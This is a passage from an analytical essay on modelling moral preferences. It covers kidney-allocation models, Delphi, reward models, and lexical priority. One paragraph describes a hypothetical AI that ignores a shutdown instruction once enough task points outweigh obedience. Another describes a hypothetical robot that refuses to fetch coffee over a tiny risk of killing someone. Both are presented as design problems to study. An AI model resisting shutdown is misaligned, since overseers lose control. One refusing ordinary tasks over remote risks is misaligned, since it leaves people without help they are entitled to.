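The first result is weaker than it looks. Suppose we number four patients 1, 2, 4 and 8. No two pairs differ by the same amount; only 8 and 2, for example, differ by 6. The numbers can therefore serve merely as labels, letting the second stage store a separate answer for each pair, including cyclic answers that prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

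Further assumptions give familiar models. If each feature's curve is a straight line and the S-shaped curve is logistic, the model is logistic regression. If the feature curves only have to rise throughout or fall throughout, each feature can have its own thresholds and bends. Allowing context features combines two older classes, with a decision tree that sorts patients by context and a separate additive model for each branch.

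### Are the axioms as weak as they look?

Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as strictly weaker than those of classical choice theory. They note in particular that the second axiom does not assume that preferences are transitive or come from a single underlying utility function. This is a fair description of the second axiom alone, but it matters little because the three axioms together imply both properties.

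To see why the three axioms rule out circles, let f(p, q) be the probability that a person chooses x over z when they choose x over y with probability p and y over z with probability q.

- If x and y are the same case, p is one half and the answer must be q. So f(½, q) = q.
- If z is the same case as x, p is 1 − q and the answer must be one half. So f(1 − q, q) = ½.
- From f(p, q) and q we can recover p, by going from x to z and then from z back to y. For a fixed q, two different values of p therefore never give the same result.

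A continuous function that never repeats a value must be either always increasing or always decreasing. If q is above ½, f rises from ½ to q as p goes from 1 − q to ½, so f is always increasing, and f(p) is above q whenever p is above ½. So someone who usually prefers x to y, and y to z, must prefer x to z more reliably than they prefer y to z.

The theorem goes further and derives the single score. Cousins and colleagues say that the axioms describe an ideal which people sometimes violate, and acknowledge that together they imply a strong form of transitivity. The class therefore cannot represent the choices of the interviewee who looked at dependents only when two patients' life years were close, since that person could choose patient A over B, B over C, and C over A.

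The third axiom is also stronger than it appears. It cannot strictly hold for a questionnaire with a finite number of possible patients, and the first study that Cousins and colleagues used had only 81. It also cannot hold for someone who is always certain, because that person never chooses an option with a probability like 0.7. Assuming infinitely many possible patients and some uncertainty may be an acceptable idealisation, but both assumptions are substantial.

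The axioms even exclude one of the shortcuts that motivated the class. Consider a person who counts how many features favour each patient and chooses the patient with more:

| Patient | Dependents | Life years gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| J | 3 | 15 | 2 |
| K | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| L | 1 | 20 | 4 |

J beats K on dependents and life years. K beats L on dependents and waiting time. But L beats J on life years and waiting time, so no scores can reproduce this person's choices. Cousins and colleagues list counting among the possible second-stage rules, but the models they fitted add up edited numbers, which gives each patient a score. Their two-stage model beat both the logistic model and the neural network for four of their five simulated people. The exception was the person who decided purely by counting, probably because counting can produce cycles like the one above, though they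 do not give this explanation.

### How accurate are the different classes?

Cousins and colleagues tested the classes on data from the two-week stability study described earlier. After they removed repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks, 15 people remained from the first study and 40 from the second, with over 300 answers each on average. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70 per cent of the answers for training and the rest for testing, and repeated this 20 times. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those in the interviews, and generated 1,000 answers from each.

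| Class | 15 people | 40 people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Additive, with smooth curves | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Bradley–Terry, with a neural network as the score | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

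On real people, the two-stage class was at most one point more accurate than logistic regression. The flexible classes generally did worse, even with hundreds of answers from each person. Ordinary additive models can also fit straight lines, so they were probably less accurate because they had too much freedom for the amount of data. The two-stage models had less freedom because Cousins and colleagues required each curve to either rise or fall throughout and penalised large differences between contexts. These restrictions may explain much of the two-stage class's advantage over ordinary additive models.

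The low figures for decision trees do not show that people rarely think in if-then rules. The logistic models used the differences between the two patients' features, so swapping the patients automatically reversed the prediction. The trees received each patient's features separately and had to learn this symmetry from the answers. A tree also needs many branches to determine which patient would gain more life years, while a single subtraction is enough. A fairer test would use trees to score each patient and then compare the scores.

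The results were different for simulated people. Logistic regression fell behind by four points because these people used thresholds and flattening curves that a straight line cannot fit. Most of the gain came simply from allowing curves, since ordinary additive models reached 0.88. But Cousins and colleagues built the simulated people from the kinds of rules that inspired the class, so the results show that the method can recover such rules when they are present, but not how often real people follow them.

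Thresholds may matter so much less for real people because few participants in these studies used them, but the questionnaire may also have made them hard to detect. In both studies, patients could have only 0, 1 or 2 dependents. Suppose someone gives a patient 1.5 points for having any dependents and 1 point for each decade of life gained, which can be one, two or three. These two features give nine possible patients, who form 33 pairs that are not tied under this rule. A linear score that gives 0.75 points per dependent and the same points per decade gets 31 of the 33 right. So although the rule is nonlinear, the best linear model would get only about 6 per cent of the answers wrong, and fewer if other features often decided the choice. A questionnaire with patients who had up to five dependents would separate the two rules better.

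### One participant's rule

A two-stage model can describe a person's judgments in more detail than a linear model even when the two are almost equally accurate, as participant P4 in the first study shows. Patients in that study differed in dependents, decades of life gained, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes. According to the fitted two-stage model, dependents and drinking mattered most to P4 and past crimes hardly mattered. Going from no dependents to one counted for much more than going from one to two, and decades of life gained mattered only when a patient had no dependents. The linear model also found that dependents and drinking mattered most and crimes least, but it could not represent the other two patterns.

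| Comparison, other features equal | Two-stage model of P4 | Any linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 decades against 1, neither patient has dependents | Prefers 3 decades | Some preference |
| 3 decades against 1, both patients have one dependent | Close to a tie | Exactly the same preference |
| 1 dependent against none | Strong preference for 1 | Some preference |
| 2 dependents against 1 | Weak preference for 2 | Exactly the same preference |

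If the two-stage model is right, a system using the linear model would give priority to the wrong patients in a predictable set of cases. When choosing between two parents, it would favour the one who stood to gain more time, although P4 regarded the two as about equal.

The evidence that the two-stage model is right about P4 is weak, however. It predicted 78 per cent of P4's answers, against 76 per cent for the linear model and 70 per cent for the decision tree. If P4 gave about the average number of answers, each test used about 115, so the two-stage model's lead over the linear one was two or three answers per test. Its accuracy also varied by about five percentage points from one test to another. P4 was harder to predict than most participants, perhaps because of response noise or because the real rule is more complicated than either model. Nobody asked P4 whether the description sounded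 right, and Cousins and colleagues say that user studies are still needed to check whether people understand and trust such models.

On random pairs of patients like these, a class that represents thresholds and context predicts about as well as the linear model, so researchers need not choose the linear model for the sake of accuracy. The two classes may still give different advice. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time could disagree on as many as 20 per cent of pairs, if they are never wrong about the same pair. High accuracy is also weak evidence that people really edit features and then combine them, just as it was weak evidence that people add features up.

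A more direct test would find the pairs on which the two fitted models disagree most and ask the person about each pair several times. For P4, a handful of comparisons between patients who both have one dependent would be more informative than hundreds of random ones. This test would choose questions by the disagreement between two classes, whereas the active learning that went wrong when the person's rule lay outside the class chose them by the uncertainty within one. The test would not settle whether a system should copy a shortcut it has found.

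### Judging when a rule may be broken

In both designs so far, a judgment depends directly on the recorded facts. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) adds a step between the facts and the judgment. It models judgments about whether someone may break a rule, with queueing as the example.

Computer scientists often represent conditional preferences with a CP-net, a diagram whose arrows show which preferences depend on which other choices. If someone prefers white wine with fish and red wine with meat, an arrow runs from the main course to the wine. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* finds that CP-nets cannot represent its data and generalises them to what it calls SEP-nets. In a SEP-net, the facts of a scenario influence how a person evaluates it, and both are linked to the person's preference.

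Suppose someone walks to the front of a queue to ask a quick question. The facts might include where the queue is and what the person wants. The evaluations might include how long everyone else will have to wait and how much the person gains. Two observers could disagree about whether cutting in is acceptable only because one expects a long delay and the other doesn't. In a model that goes straight from facts to judgments, this disagreement would appear as a difference in their moral weights. A model with evaluations as an intermediate step could show that they give delay the same weight but expect different amounts of it.

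This is an advantage for anyone who wants a machine to act on people's values and not on their mistaken estimates. However, researchers need to learn people's evaluations as well as their verdicts, so each case takes more work. The diagram drawn from the study's data is also partial, and the paper presents it as a first step. The paper adds that the data begin to suggest that people are rigid about rules when they think fast and flexible when they think slowly. If so, even a complete diagram might describe someone's judgments in only one of these two conditions.

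### Learning contexts from the judgments themselves

In all these methods, designers decide which features describe a case. In *Morality is Contextual*, Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025) try to learn the relevant contexts from written scenarios and people's reactions to them. They wrote 300 short scenarios, 50 for each of six actions, including euthanasia, stealing and lying out of self-interest. Each of the 101 participants read 50 scenarios and answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for each, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

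Their method, called COMETH, first uses a language model to identify the action in each scenario. For each action, it then groups scenarios that people judged similarly into "moral contexts". One scenario describes a farmer who shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night. The reported shares correspond to 17 people, of whom ten supported him, four were neutral and three blamed him. The program compares these shares with the average for each existing context, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The divergence from the closest context was about 0.06, below the limit of 0.12, so the program added the scenario to that context. If no context had been close enough, it would have created a new one. It also merges contexts that become too similar.

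A language model lists short descriptions that distinguish the contexts, such as "armed attacker" or "late at night", and marks which apply to each scenario. The program learns a weight for each description, uses the weights to assign a new scenario to a context, and predicts that context's most common judgment.

The groups are probably less well defined than they look. Morlat and colleagues chose the limit of 0.12 using artificial samples of 1,000 answers each, but the real scenarios had only about 17 answers each. By a rough calculation, chance alone would push a scenario beyond the limit about one time in eight, even if it belonged to a context whose true shares were known exactly. Some contexts may therefore reflect who happened to answer.

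Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the majority judgment in about 60 per cent of scenarios, while language models asked directly match it in about 30. This headline comparison exaggerates the benefit, partly because the smaller language models often failed to answer in the required form. The largest, Qwen 80B, always used the required form. On average it matched the majority in 44 to 46 per cent of scenarios alone and 57 to 63 per cent as part of COMETH, depending on the prompt. The gain also varied greatly between actions:

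| Action | Qwen 80B alone | Qwen 80B with COMETH |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia | 10–24% | 62–76% |
| Killing to protect | 54% | 90–92% |
| Stealing | 30–36% | 76–82% |
| Illegal protest | 58–68% | 52–56% |
| Lying to give support | 56–60% | 30–40% |
| Lying out of self-interest | 42–46% | 26–36% |

COMETH did far better than the language model alone on three actions and worse on the other three. Even the improvements are hard to attribute to its use of contexts, because COMETH had learned from these participants' judgments of other scenarios and the language model had not. A fairer comparison would give the language model the same judgments.

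The choice of grouping method does not seem to limit accuracy. When Morlat and colleagues used k-means, a standard clustering method, the most common judgment in a scenario's group matched the scenario's own about 90 per cent of the time on average. Their own method was equally accurate, though they found its groups finer and more stable. Both methods placed scenarios using judgments people had already given. When the program had to place a scenario using only descriptions drawn from the text, accuracy fell to about 60 per cent. Descriptions the researchers wrote by hand worked very well for euthanasia and illegal protest, but less well for some other actions. The main difficulty with new scenarios was therefore finding the features that determine which group they belong to.

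## Do language models escape the choice of a hypothesis class?

Most of the models so far needed a designer to list the features of a case. A language model can read a description in ordinary words instead. If a patient once donated a kidney to a sibling, someone can include that in the description.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presents Delphi, a language model that gives verdicts on short descriptions of everyday acts.

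| Description | Delphi's output |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | It's wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | It's okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | It's wrong |

Mentioning a child changes the verdict in one case but not in the other. A designer would have to think of this interaction and build it into an additive model, but Delphi learned it from examples. Language models therefore don't need the list of features. They still need some way to favour some rules over others, and most of the decisions behind it are harder to see than a list.

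### What still restricts a model that reads text

A large neural network can represent an enormous range of rules. As the kidney example with 16 patients showed, a learner that treats every possible rule alike cannot predict any answer it has not seen. Language models generalise from a few thousand moral judgments, so they must favour some rules over others. Much of that preference comes from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Rules that resemble patterns in that text are easy to learn afterwards, while others may need far more examples. Researchers cannot inspect this preference as they could a list of features, because nobody wrote it down.

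The method of fine-tuning can restrict the model further. Low-rank adaptation, a cheap and popular method, leaves each pretrained table of weights W unchanged and learns only a correction:

W′ = W + BA

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. A correction of rank 8 is specified by only 65,536, because B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows. The learner can reach only models that differ from the pretrained one by corrections of this form. These models form a hypothesis class in the ordinary sense, centred on the pretrained model.

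The answer format matters too. Delphi puts each act into one of three categories (positive, discretionary or negative) and adds a short phrase. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Word on Machine Ethics* that Delphi answered "It's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Doing so would be unwise, but hardly immoral. A single scale for morality, health, manners and religious rules gives the model no clear way to distinguish them.

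Text also brings in unwanted features, such as the order of the patients and the earlier conversation. The 2025 study *Who Gets the Kidney?* gave nine language models 14 choices between patients, then reversed the order of the patients. Claude 3.5 Haiku switched to a different patient in five of the 14 cases, and only two of the models never switched. A small model fitted to the differences between patients cannot make this mistake. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku also prioritized drinking habits over age when earlier questions and answers stayed in the conversation, but age over drinking habits when each question was asked separately.

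Somebody also has to decide what the text includes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that builds its prompts, calls its tools and keeps track of its state. If a hospital used such an agent, whoever wrote the harness would control which parts of a patient's record reached the model. This is feature selection again, and an ethics committee might not think to look for it in the harness.

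### How a reward model learns from comparisons

AI laboratories often train language models with a reward model, which scores possible outputs. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next word, with one that gives a single number. For a prompt x and a response y, the score is

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where h is a list of perhaps several thousand numbers that the network computes from the text, and w is a list of weights. This is a linear model, except that the network also learns the features. It can therefore represent thresholds and interactions that a linear model of dependents and waiting time cannot.

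Annotators then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. For each pair, training reduces the loss

−log σ( r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model from the kidney questionnaire. Training pushes the preferred response's score up relative to the other's, with a strength of 0.5 when the scores are equal, about 0.05 when the preferred response leads by 3 points, and about 0.95 when it trails by 3. Once the scores fit the comparisons, the developers train a second language model to produce responses that score highly.

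A larger network does not remove the assumptions built into this formula. The model still cannot represent circular preferences, and the hesitation it predicts depends only on the gap between two scores. Most importantly for moral questions, the formula treats all the answers as if they came from one person who sometimes wavers.

If 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer response A to response B, and 40 per cent firmly prefer B, the best-fitting reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator leaned slightly towards A and chose it 60 per cent of the time, so the reward model cannot distinguish disagreement among annotators from weak preferences they all share.

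The next stage can then hide the division altogether. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original language model. The solution gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × exp( r / β )

If the original model produced A and B equally often, the results are as follows.

| Penalty strength β | Share of A after training |
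|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The trained model reproduces the annotators' split when β is 1, but when β is 0.1, the view held by 40 per cent of them almost disappears. Engineers set β mainly to keep the text fluent and the training stable, but here it also determines how often a user sees the minority's answer.

Researchers can relax these assumptions one at a time. The 2025 paper *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* drops the assumption that the curve is logistic but keeps the single score. A network that reads both responses together and returns the probability of choosing one of them needs no score, so it can represent circular preferences. The developers must then define what makes a response best. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each time with probability 0.7, every response wins half its comparisons on average. The only policy that no single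 response beats more than half the time is to give each of the three a third of the time.

A reward model could also return a range of scores for each response, to show where people disagree. Developers could not learn this range from anonymous comparisons alone, because a sharply divided group can produce the same totals as a group whose members are all lukewarm. They would have to record who gave each answer and ask some people the same question again.

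### From ETHICS to Delphi

In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released the ETHICS dataset, an early attempt to teach language models moral judgment directly. It contains scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, the model judges whether what a character did was wrong, in scenarios from a sentence to several paragraphs long. Jiang and colleagues explain that the dataset's designers deliberately left out divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Each question therefore has a fairly clear answer, but high accuracy is little evidence of how a model handles cases on which people disagree.

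Delphi followed in 2021, on a much larger scale. Jiang and colleagues took Unicorn, an 11-billion-parameter language model already trained on commonsense questions, and trained it further on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains 1.7 million examples drawn from ETHICS and other datasets. Most of the examples came from Social Chemistry, in which crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about situations taken from Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories.

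The 1.7 million examples come from far fewer human judgments. Social Chemistry has about 292,000 rules of thumb, and Jiang and colleagues got several examples from the same action by presenting it as a statement and as a question, with and without its background. They also reversed rules automatically, so "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" yielded "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" as a claim the model should reject. These variations are a sensible way to make a model less sensitive to wording, but they add no information about what people think.

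Delphi gave the correct judgment on 92.8 per cent of examples kept out of its training, compared with 60.2 per cent for GPT-3, a general language model from 2020. Delphi had been trained on other examples from the same datasets, and GPT-3 had not. The gap is good evidence that a language model can learn how these annotators judged, but weaker evidence that it would agree with them on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

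### Is a moral verdict ever only a description?

Talat and colleagues objected to Delphi within weeks of its release, partly because of its data. Where the source datasets gave demographic details, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States. The descriptions they judged also lack context that can change people's answers. In an experiment Talat and colleagues cite, participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

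Their main objection would apply even to perfect data. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the average can be very accurate, as Francis Galton reported in 1907, because the ox has a weight that anyone can check. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of Roma, and a model that averaged the judgments of people there would repeat the prejudice. Societies have given up such views, including the acceptance of slavery, because dissenters argued with the majority. Nobody can argue with an average, and no one person holds the resulting view or has to answer for it.

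They also reject the claim that Delphi merely describes what people think, arguing that telling a user an act is wrong is prescriptive. *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) extends the critique to other systems that predict moral judgments from text.

Jiang and colleagues, joined by the philosopher Regina Rini as a co-author, replied in a revised version of their paper. They maintain that their aim is strictly descriptive, and that using the results to say how people or machines ought to act would require further arguments. They base their method on a procedure John Rawls proposed in 1951, which is to collect many people's judgments, state the common patterns as principles and extend them to new cases. They accept that this procedure alone would pass on shared prejudices. Rawls later added that we should also use general principles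 of justice to correct the judgments, and Jiang and colleagues agree that machine ethics needs both the procedure and the correction.

The reply answers the charge of confusing popularity with truth, but it is less successful in two other respects. First, Delphi goes straight from judgments to verdicts, without producing principles that people can examine and dispute, as Rawls's procedure does. Second, a strictly descriptive model of people who disagree should report the disagreement, for example with "About 60 per cent of these annotators would call this wrong", because "It's wrong" leaves out whose opinion it is.

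The designers' own moral views also affected the data. Jiang and colleagues included a collection of offensive social media posts, labelled as bad, to reduce racist and sexist verdicts. This was surely a good decision, but it was a moral one, and it shows that designers' moral views can shape a language model through the choice of examples, as they can shape a small model through the choice of features.

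Delphi's later uses make the descriptive defence harder to rely on. In follow-up studies, researchers used it to steer agents in text-based games towards social norms and to help detect unsafe dialogue, so its verdicts served as a standard of behaviour. Talat and colleagues would prefer to leave moral judgments to people and build safety into systems directly, just as cars have seat belts, which work without any model of ethics. General chatbots have made that division harder to maintain because, as Zhang and colleagues note, people now ask chatbots whether they acted well in personal conflicts.

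### Do language models add up a person's acts?

A model that reads whole descriptions can combine facts in complicated ways. Zhang and colleagues built the Moral Composition Arena to test whether current models do. They first showed each of ten models pairs of people, with each person described by a single act, and asked which person was morally better. Each of the 229 acts appeared in about 15 comparisons per model. The researchers turned the choices into ratings using Elo, the chess rating system, which is the Bradley–Terry model on another scale. Every rating starts at 1,000, and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of being chosen.

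They then described each person by two acts. They chose 20 acts, with one extreme wrong, one minor wrong, one minor virtue and one extreme virtue for each of five moral concerns (care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity). Pairing acts from different concerns gave 160 profiles. Each model made 1,200 choices between profiles, which produced a second set of ratings. The two stages together contain 29,134 choices.

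If a model simply adds, the sum of its ratings for two acts should predict its rating of a person who did both. On average, the sums explained 73 per cent of the variance in the profile ratings. That figure is hard to interpret on its own, because ratings based on about 15 comparisons are noisy, so even a model that simply added would fall short of 100 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues handled this problem well for another result. The profile ratings were less spread out than the sums, with an average slope of 0.862 where exact addition would give 1. To see how much of this shortfall came from the rating method, they simulated a judge that always added the act ratings exactly and ran it through both stages. Its slope was 0.973, so the method explains only a small part of the shortfall. The corrected slope for the real models is 0.889.

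The clearest departure from addition involves extreme acts. One kind of profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong. For example, a person had pulled a stranger and an infant from a burning car, and had also had drinks with a colleague during work hours without the boss knowing. The other kind combined two minor virtues, such as enforcing a rule and giving a homeless person a spare sandwich.

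| Profile | Average sum of act ratings | Average profile rating |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme virtue and minor wrong | 2,119.0 | 1,098.4 |
| Two minor virtues | 2,120.1 | 1,063.4 |

Although the sums are almost equal, the person with the extreme virtue leads by 35 points and is ahead in all ten models. The effect is not large, since a 35-point lead under the Elo formula corresponds to winning about 55 per cent of direct comparisons.

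An act that wins every comparison could be far better than its rating suggests, which might create a false premium for extreme acts. Zhang and colleagues checked this by dropping profiles containing any act that had won or lost every comparison, and the premium rose to 42.6 points. It also remained when they allowed a curved relation between sums and profile ratings. However, their confidence interval of 24.5 to 43.0 points treats the 20 acts as fixed, so it does not show how much the premium would change with other acts. Some of the labels also look odd, such as "minor virtue" for volunteering to treat highly contagious patients during a deadly epidemic.

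These results suggest that language models can depart from addition but stay fairly close to it, at least when judging two acts. The study could not detect circular judgments, because the ratings used a single score. It also could not distinguish adding from averaging, because every profile had two acts and both rules rank such profiles identically.

### Where people split and the models do not

Zhang and colleagues also gave ten of the comparisons between profiles to 25 people. In five comparisons, one profile had a much higher sum of ratings, and the participants chose the profile that the models rated higher in 114 of 125 answers (91 per cent). In the other five, one profile combined an extreme virtue with a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. The participants agreed with the models in only 78 of these 125 answers (62 per cent), and the 95 per cent interval of 49 to 76 includes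 an even split. All ten models' ratings favoured the same profile every time.

This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. A model's rating summarises many choices, while each human answer is a single choice that may include response noise. If the researchers had calculated ratings from the participants' pooled answers, those ratings would also have shown one winner per comparison, and it would have matched the models' winner in all ten. Still, the ratings of ten models from nine companies showed no sign of a disagreement that appeared among just 25 people.

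*Who Gets the Kidney?* measured the spread of answers more directly. Each of its 14 questions described two patients by age, drinking habits and number of dependents. People had answered the same questions in an earlier study, and the researchers asked each language model all 14 questions 60 times. Among people, 17.3 per cent of answers went against the majority's choice. Among the language models, the share of answers that differed from the model's own most common choice ranged from 0.2 per cent for Llama 3.3 to 6.2 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

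The human figure measures disagreement between people, whereas the models' figures measure how often one model disagrees with itself. A fairer human benchmark for consistency would be how often one person gives different answers to the same question. In the stability studies, people rarely did this on easy pairs. The study's justification for its comparison is that a hospital would query a single system repeatedly. That is a good reason if the system is supposed to represent the public, but consistency is not a fault if the system is supposed to act like one careful judge.

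The models also differed from people in which patient they chose. They nearly always agreed with people when one patient was better on every feature, but often sided with the minority on hard trade-offs. They gave more weight than people did to life years gained and work hours after the transplant, and less to waiting time. In comparisons of eight types of patient, 289 people on average put age ahead of drinking habits, but many of the models did the reverse. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, while people sometimes chose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had had cancer.

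When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it across most of the questions and the models almost never did. Replacing the coin flip with "both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference for most models. All of these models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may choose such options more often.

### What fine-tuning repaired

The researchers then used low-rank adaptation to fine-tune four smaller language models on the answers of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs of patients. They used each person's first 30 answers for training and the last ten for testing. For comparison, they fitted a decision tree and a small neural network to the same data. The table gives the percentage of test answers that each model predicted correctly.

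| Model | Two options, before | Two options, after | With a coin flip, before | With a coin flip, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

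Fine-tuning made every language model much more accurate. It also moved the models' preferences towards the respondents', so the models chose lighter drinkers more often and patients with fewer dependents less often. Yet the best model only matched the decision tree. With 1,320 test answers, a difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance. The ability to read text offers little advantage when three numbers describe the whole case, so this experiment cannot show what language models would add for patients with fuller histories.

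All of these models may also have been close to the highest accuracy possible, because the prompt described the two patients but not the person judging them. When the researchers showed language models a few of one person's earlier answers, the models still failed to recover that person's preferences.

Fine-tuning improved the models' handling of indecision less clearly. None of the four models had flipped a coin before fine-tuning, and all did so often afterwards. But more than 60 per cent of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where the person had flipped. The study concludes that the models had not learned when to be indecisive.

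That may be true, but these figures are weak evidence for it. Suppose people flip a coin on a random quarter of questions. A model that flips on its own random quarter has learned their behaviour perfectly, but 75 per cent of its flips will come where the person made a choice, and it will miss 75 per cent of the person's flips. A better test would compare rates for each pair of patients. If 30 per cent of people flip a coin over a given pair, the model should do so about 30 per cent of the time.

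The study suggests training models to match the distribution of human answers instead of predicting one answer at a time. The choice of labels matters at least as much. If 70 of 100 people choose patient A and training includes all 100 answers, a model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 0.7. If someone first reduces the answers to a majority label, the model minimizes its loss by giving A a probability of 1, and no later stage can recover the other 30 answers. Even a model that has learned the probability of 0.7 will choose A every time if the software always takes the most probable answer. A hospital that wanted to know how divided people were would have to keep the individual answers and have the system report the probability along with its choice.

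## Can a single score represent absolute rules, ties and incomparable values?

Using a neural network to give each patient a single score requires some of the same assumptions as using the four weights in the kidney table. Every pair of patients can be ranked, and the rankings never form a cycle. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A ties with C. A single score cannot represent moral views that conflict with these assumptions, or even some views that satisfy them all.

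### Rules that come first

One consideration has lexical priority over another if even the smallest gain on the first outweighs any gain on the second. A dictionary orders words this way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. A lexical view ranks every pair of patients and never produces a cycle.

If the features take only a few values, a single score with large enough weights can reproduce a strict priority order exactly. Suppose two features each run from 1 to 10 in whole numbers, and the first has priority. The score 10 × first + second works because one extra point on the first feature adds 10, while the second feature can offset at most 9. In the first study of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the simulated person's rule considered dependents, lighter drinking, fewer crimes and life gained, in that order. Each feature had three levels, so weights of 27,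 9, 3 and 1 per level reproduce the rule.

These weights are harder to learn than to write down, because they must be large and the penalty that keeps weights finite also shrinks large weights. For the Bradley–Terry model to assign 99 per cent probability to a choice that depends on one level of life gained, that level must be worth 4.6 points, which makes each dependent worth about 124.

Suppose waiting time determines the ranking and life years gained only break ties. If both features are continuous, no real-valued score can represent this ranking, as the economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954.

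1. For each waiting time, compare a patient who would gain 10 years with one who would gain 20. The second must score higher, so there is an interval between their scores.
2. The intervals for different waiting times cannot overlap, because everyone who has waited longer must score above everyone who has waited less.
3. Every interval contains a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each waiting time has a fraction of its own.
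4. But there are more possible waiting times than fractions, as Georg Cantor had proved in the 1870s, so no such score exists.

Hospital records have limited precision, so this result never strictly applies to them, but more precise records require larger weights. If life years vary by 20 and the hospital records waiting time in whole years, a year of waiting must be worth more than 20 life years. If it records days, a day of waiting must be worth more than 20 life years, and a year more than 7,300. Few people would let one day of waiting outweigh 20 years of life. Someone who says that waiting time comes first probably means a noticeable difference in waiting time. A rule like that can produce cycles, as with the interviewee who looked at dependents only when life years were close.

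### When outcomes are uncertain

Where the score 10 × first + second reproduces a lexical view, it does so only when the outcomes are certain. Suppose one option offers a 5 per cent chance of an extra unit of the first feature, and the other offers a sure unit of the second. The standard way to handle risk is to average the score over the possible outcomes. The first option is then worth 0.05 × 10, or 0.5 points, and loses to the second, which is worth 1. Someone with a strict lexical view would take the 5 per cent chance. A weight of 100 would fix this case but fail for a chance of one in a thousand. In general, the weight must exceed 1/p when the chance is p, so no finite weight is enough for every chance.

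Large quantities cause the same problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) considers an AI system that should always obey an instruction to shut down. Suppose obeying earns 10 points and finishing a task earns 4. With one task left, the system scores higher by obeying, but with three left, it can earn 12 points by ignoring the instruction. An infinite bonus for obeying does not help, because infinity plus 3 equals infinity plus 4, so the total would no longer show which task is more valuable. Benavoli and colleagues instead use two scores, one for obedience and one for the tasks, and compare task scores only when obedience scores are tied.

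A weaker kind of priority is easier to represent. Someone might think that one death is worse than any number of headaches, without thinking that every small harm of one kind outweighs every harm of another. If n headaches count as n/(n + 1) points of harm and a death counts as 2, no number of headaches is as bad as a death. But this scoring also fails under risk, because it treats a 1 per cent chance of a death (0.02 points) as less bad than one certain headache (0.5 points).

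A questionnaire about guaranteed outcomes can't distinguish a person with a strict lexical view from one who gives the first feature a weight of 10. Both would answer every question identically, so a learner would fit the same model to both. Questions about risk can set a lower bound on the weight. Someone who prefers a 5 per cent chance of a unit of the first feature to a sure unit of the second has a weight above 20, and someone who prefers even a one-in-a-thousand chance has a weight above 1,000. But however many of these questions a person answers, some finite weight will fit their answers.

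People who endorse an absolute rule may not accept what it implies about risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that a robot that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, because driving carries a tiny chance of killing someone. Most people drive anyway. Perhaps they give the risk a large but finite weight, or perhaps their rule forbids only intentional killing, not accidental killing. A model could predict their ordinary choices correctly and still be wrong about which explanation is true.

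### Options that resist comparison

Isaiah Berlin argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) uses this claim to argue against utility functions. A utility function ranks every state of the world, but if Berlin is right, there is no complete ranking for it to represent. Any utility function must then weight conflicting values arbitrarily, switch between inconsistent orderings, or leave out some human values.

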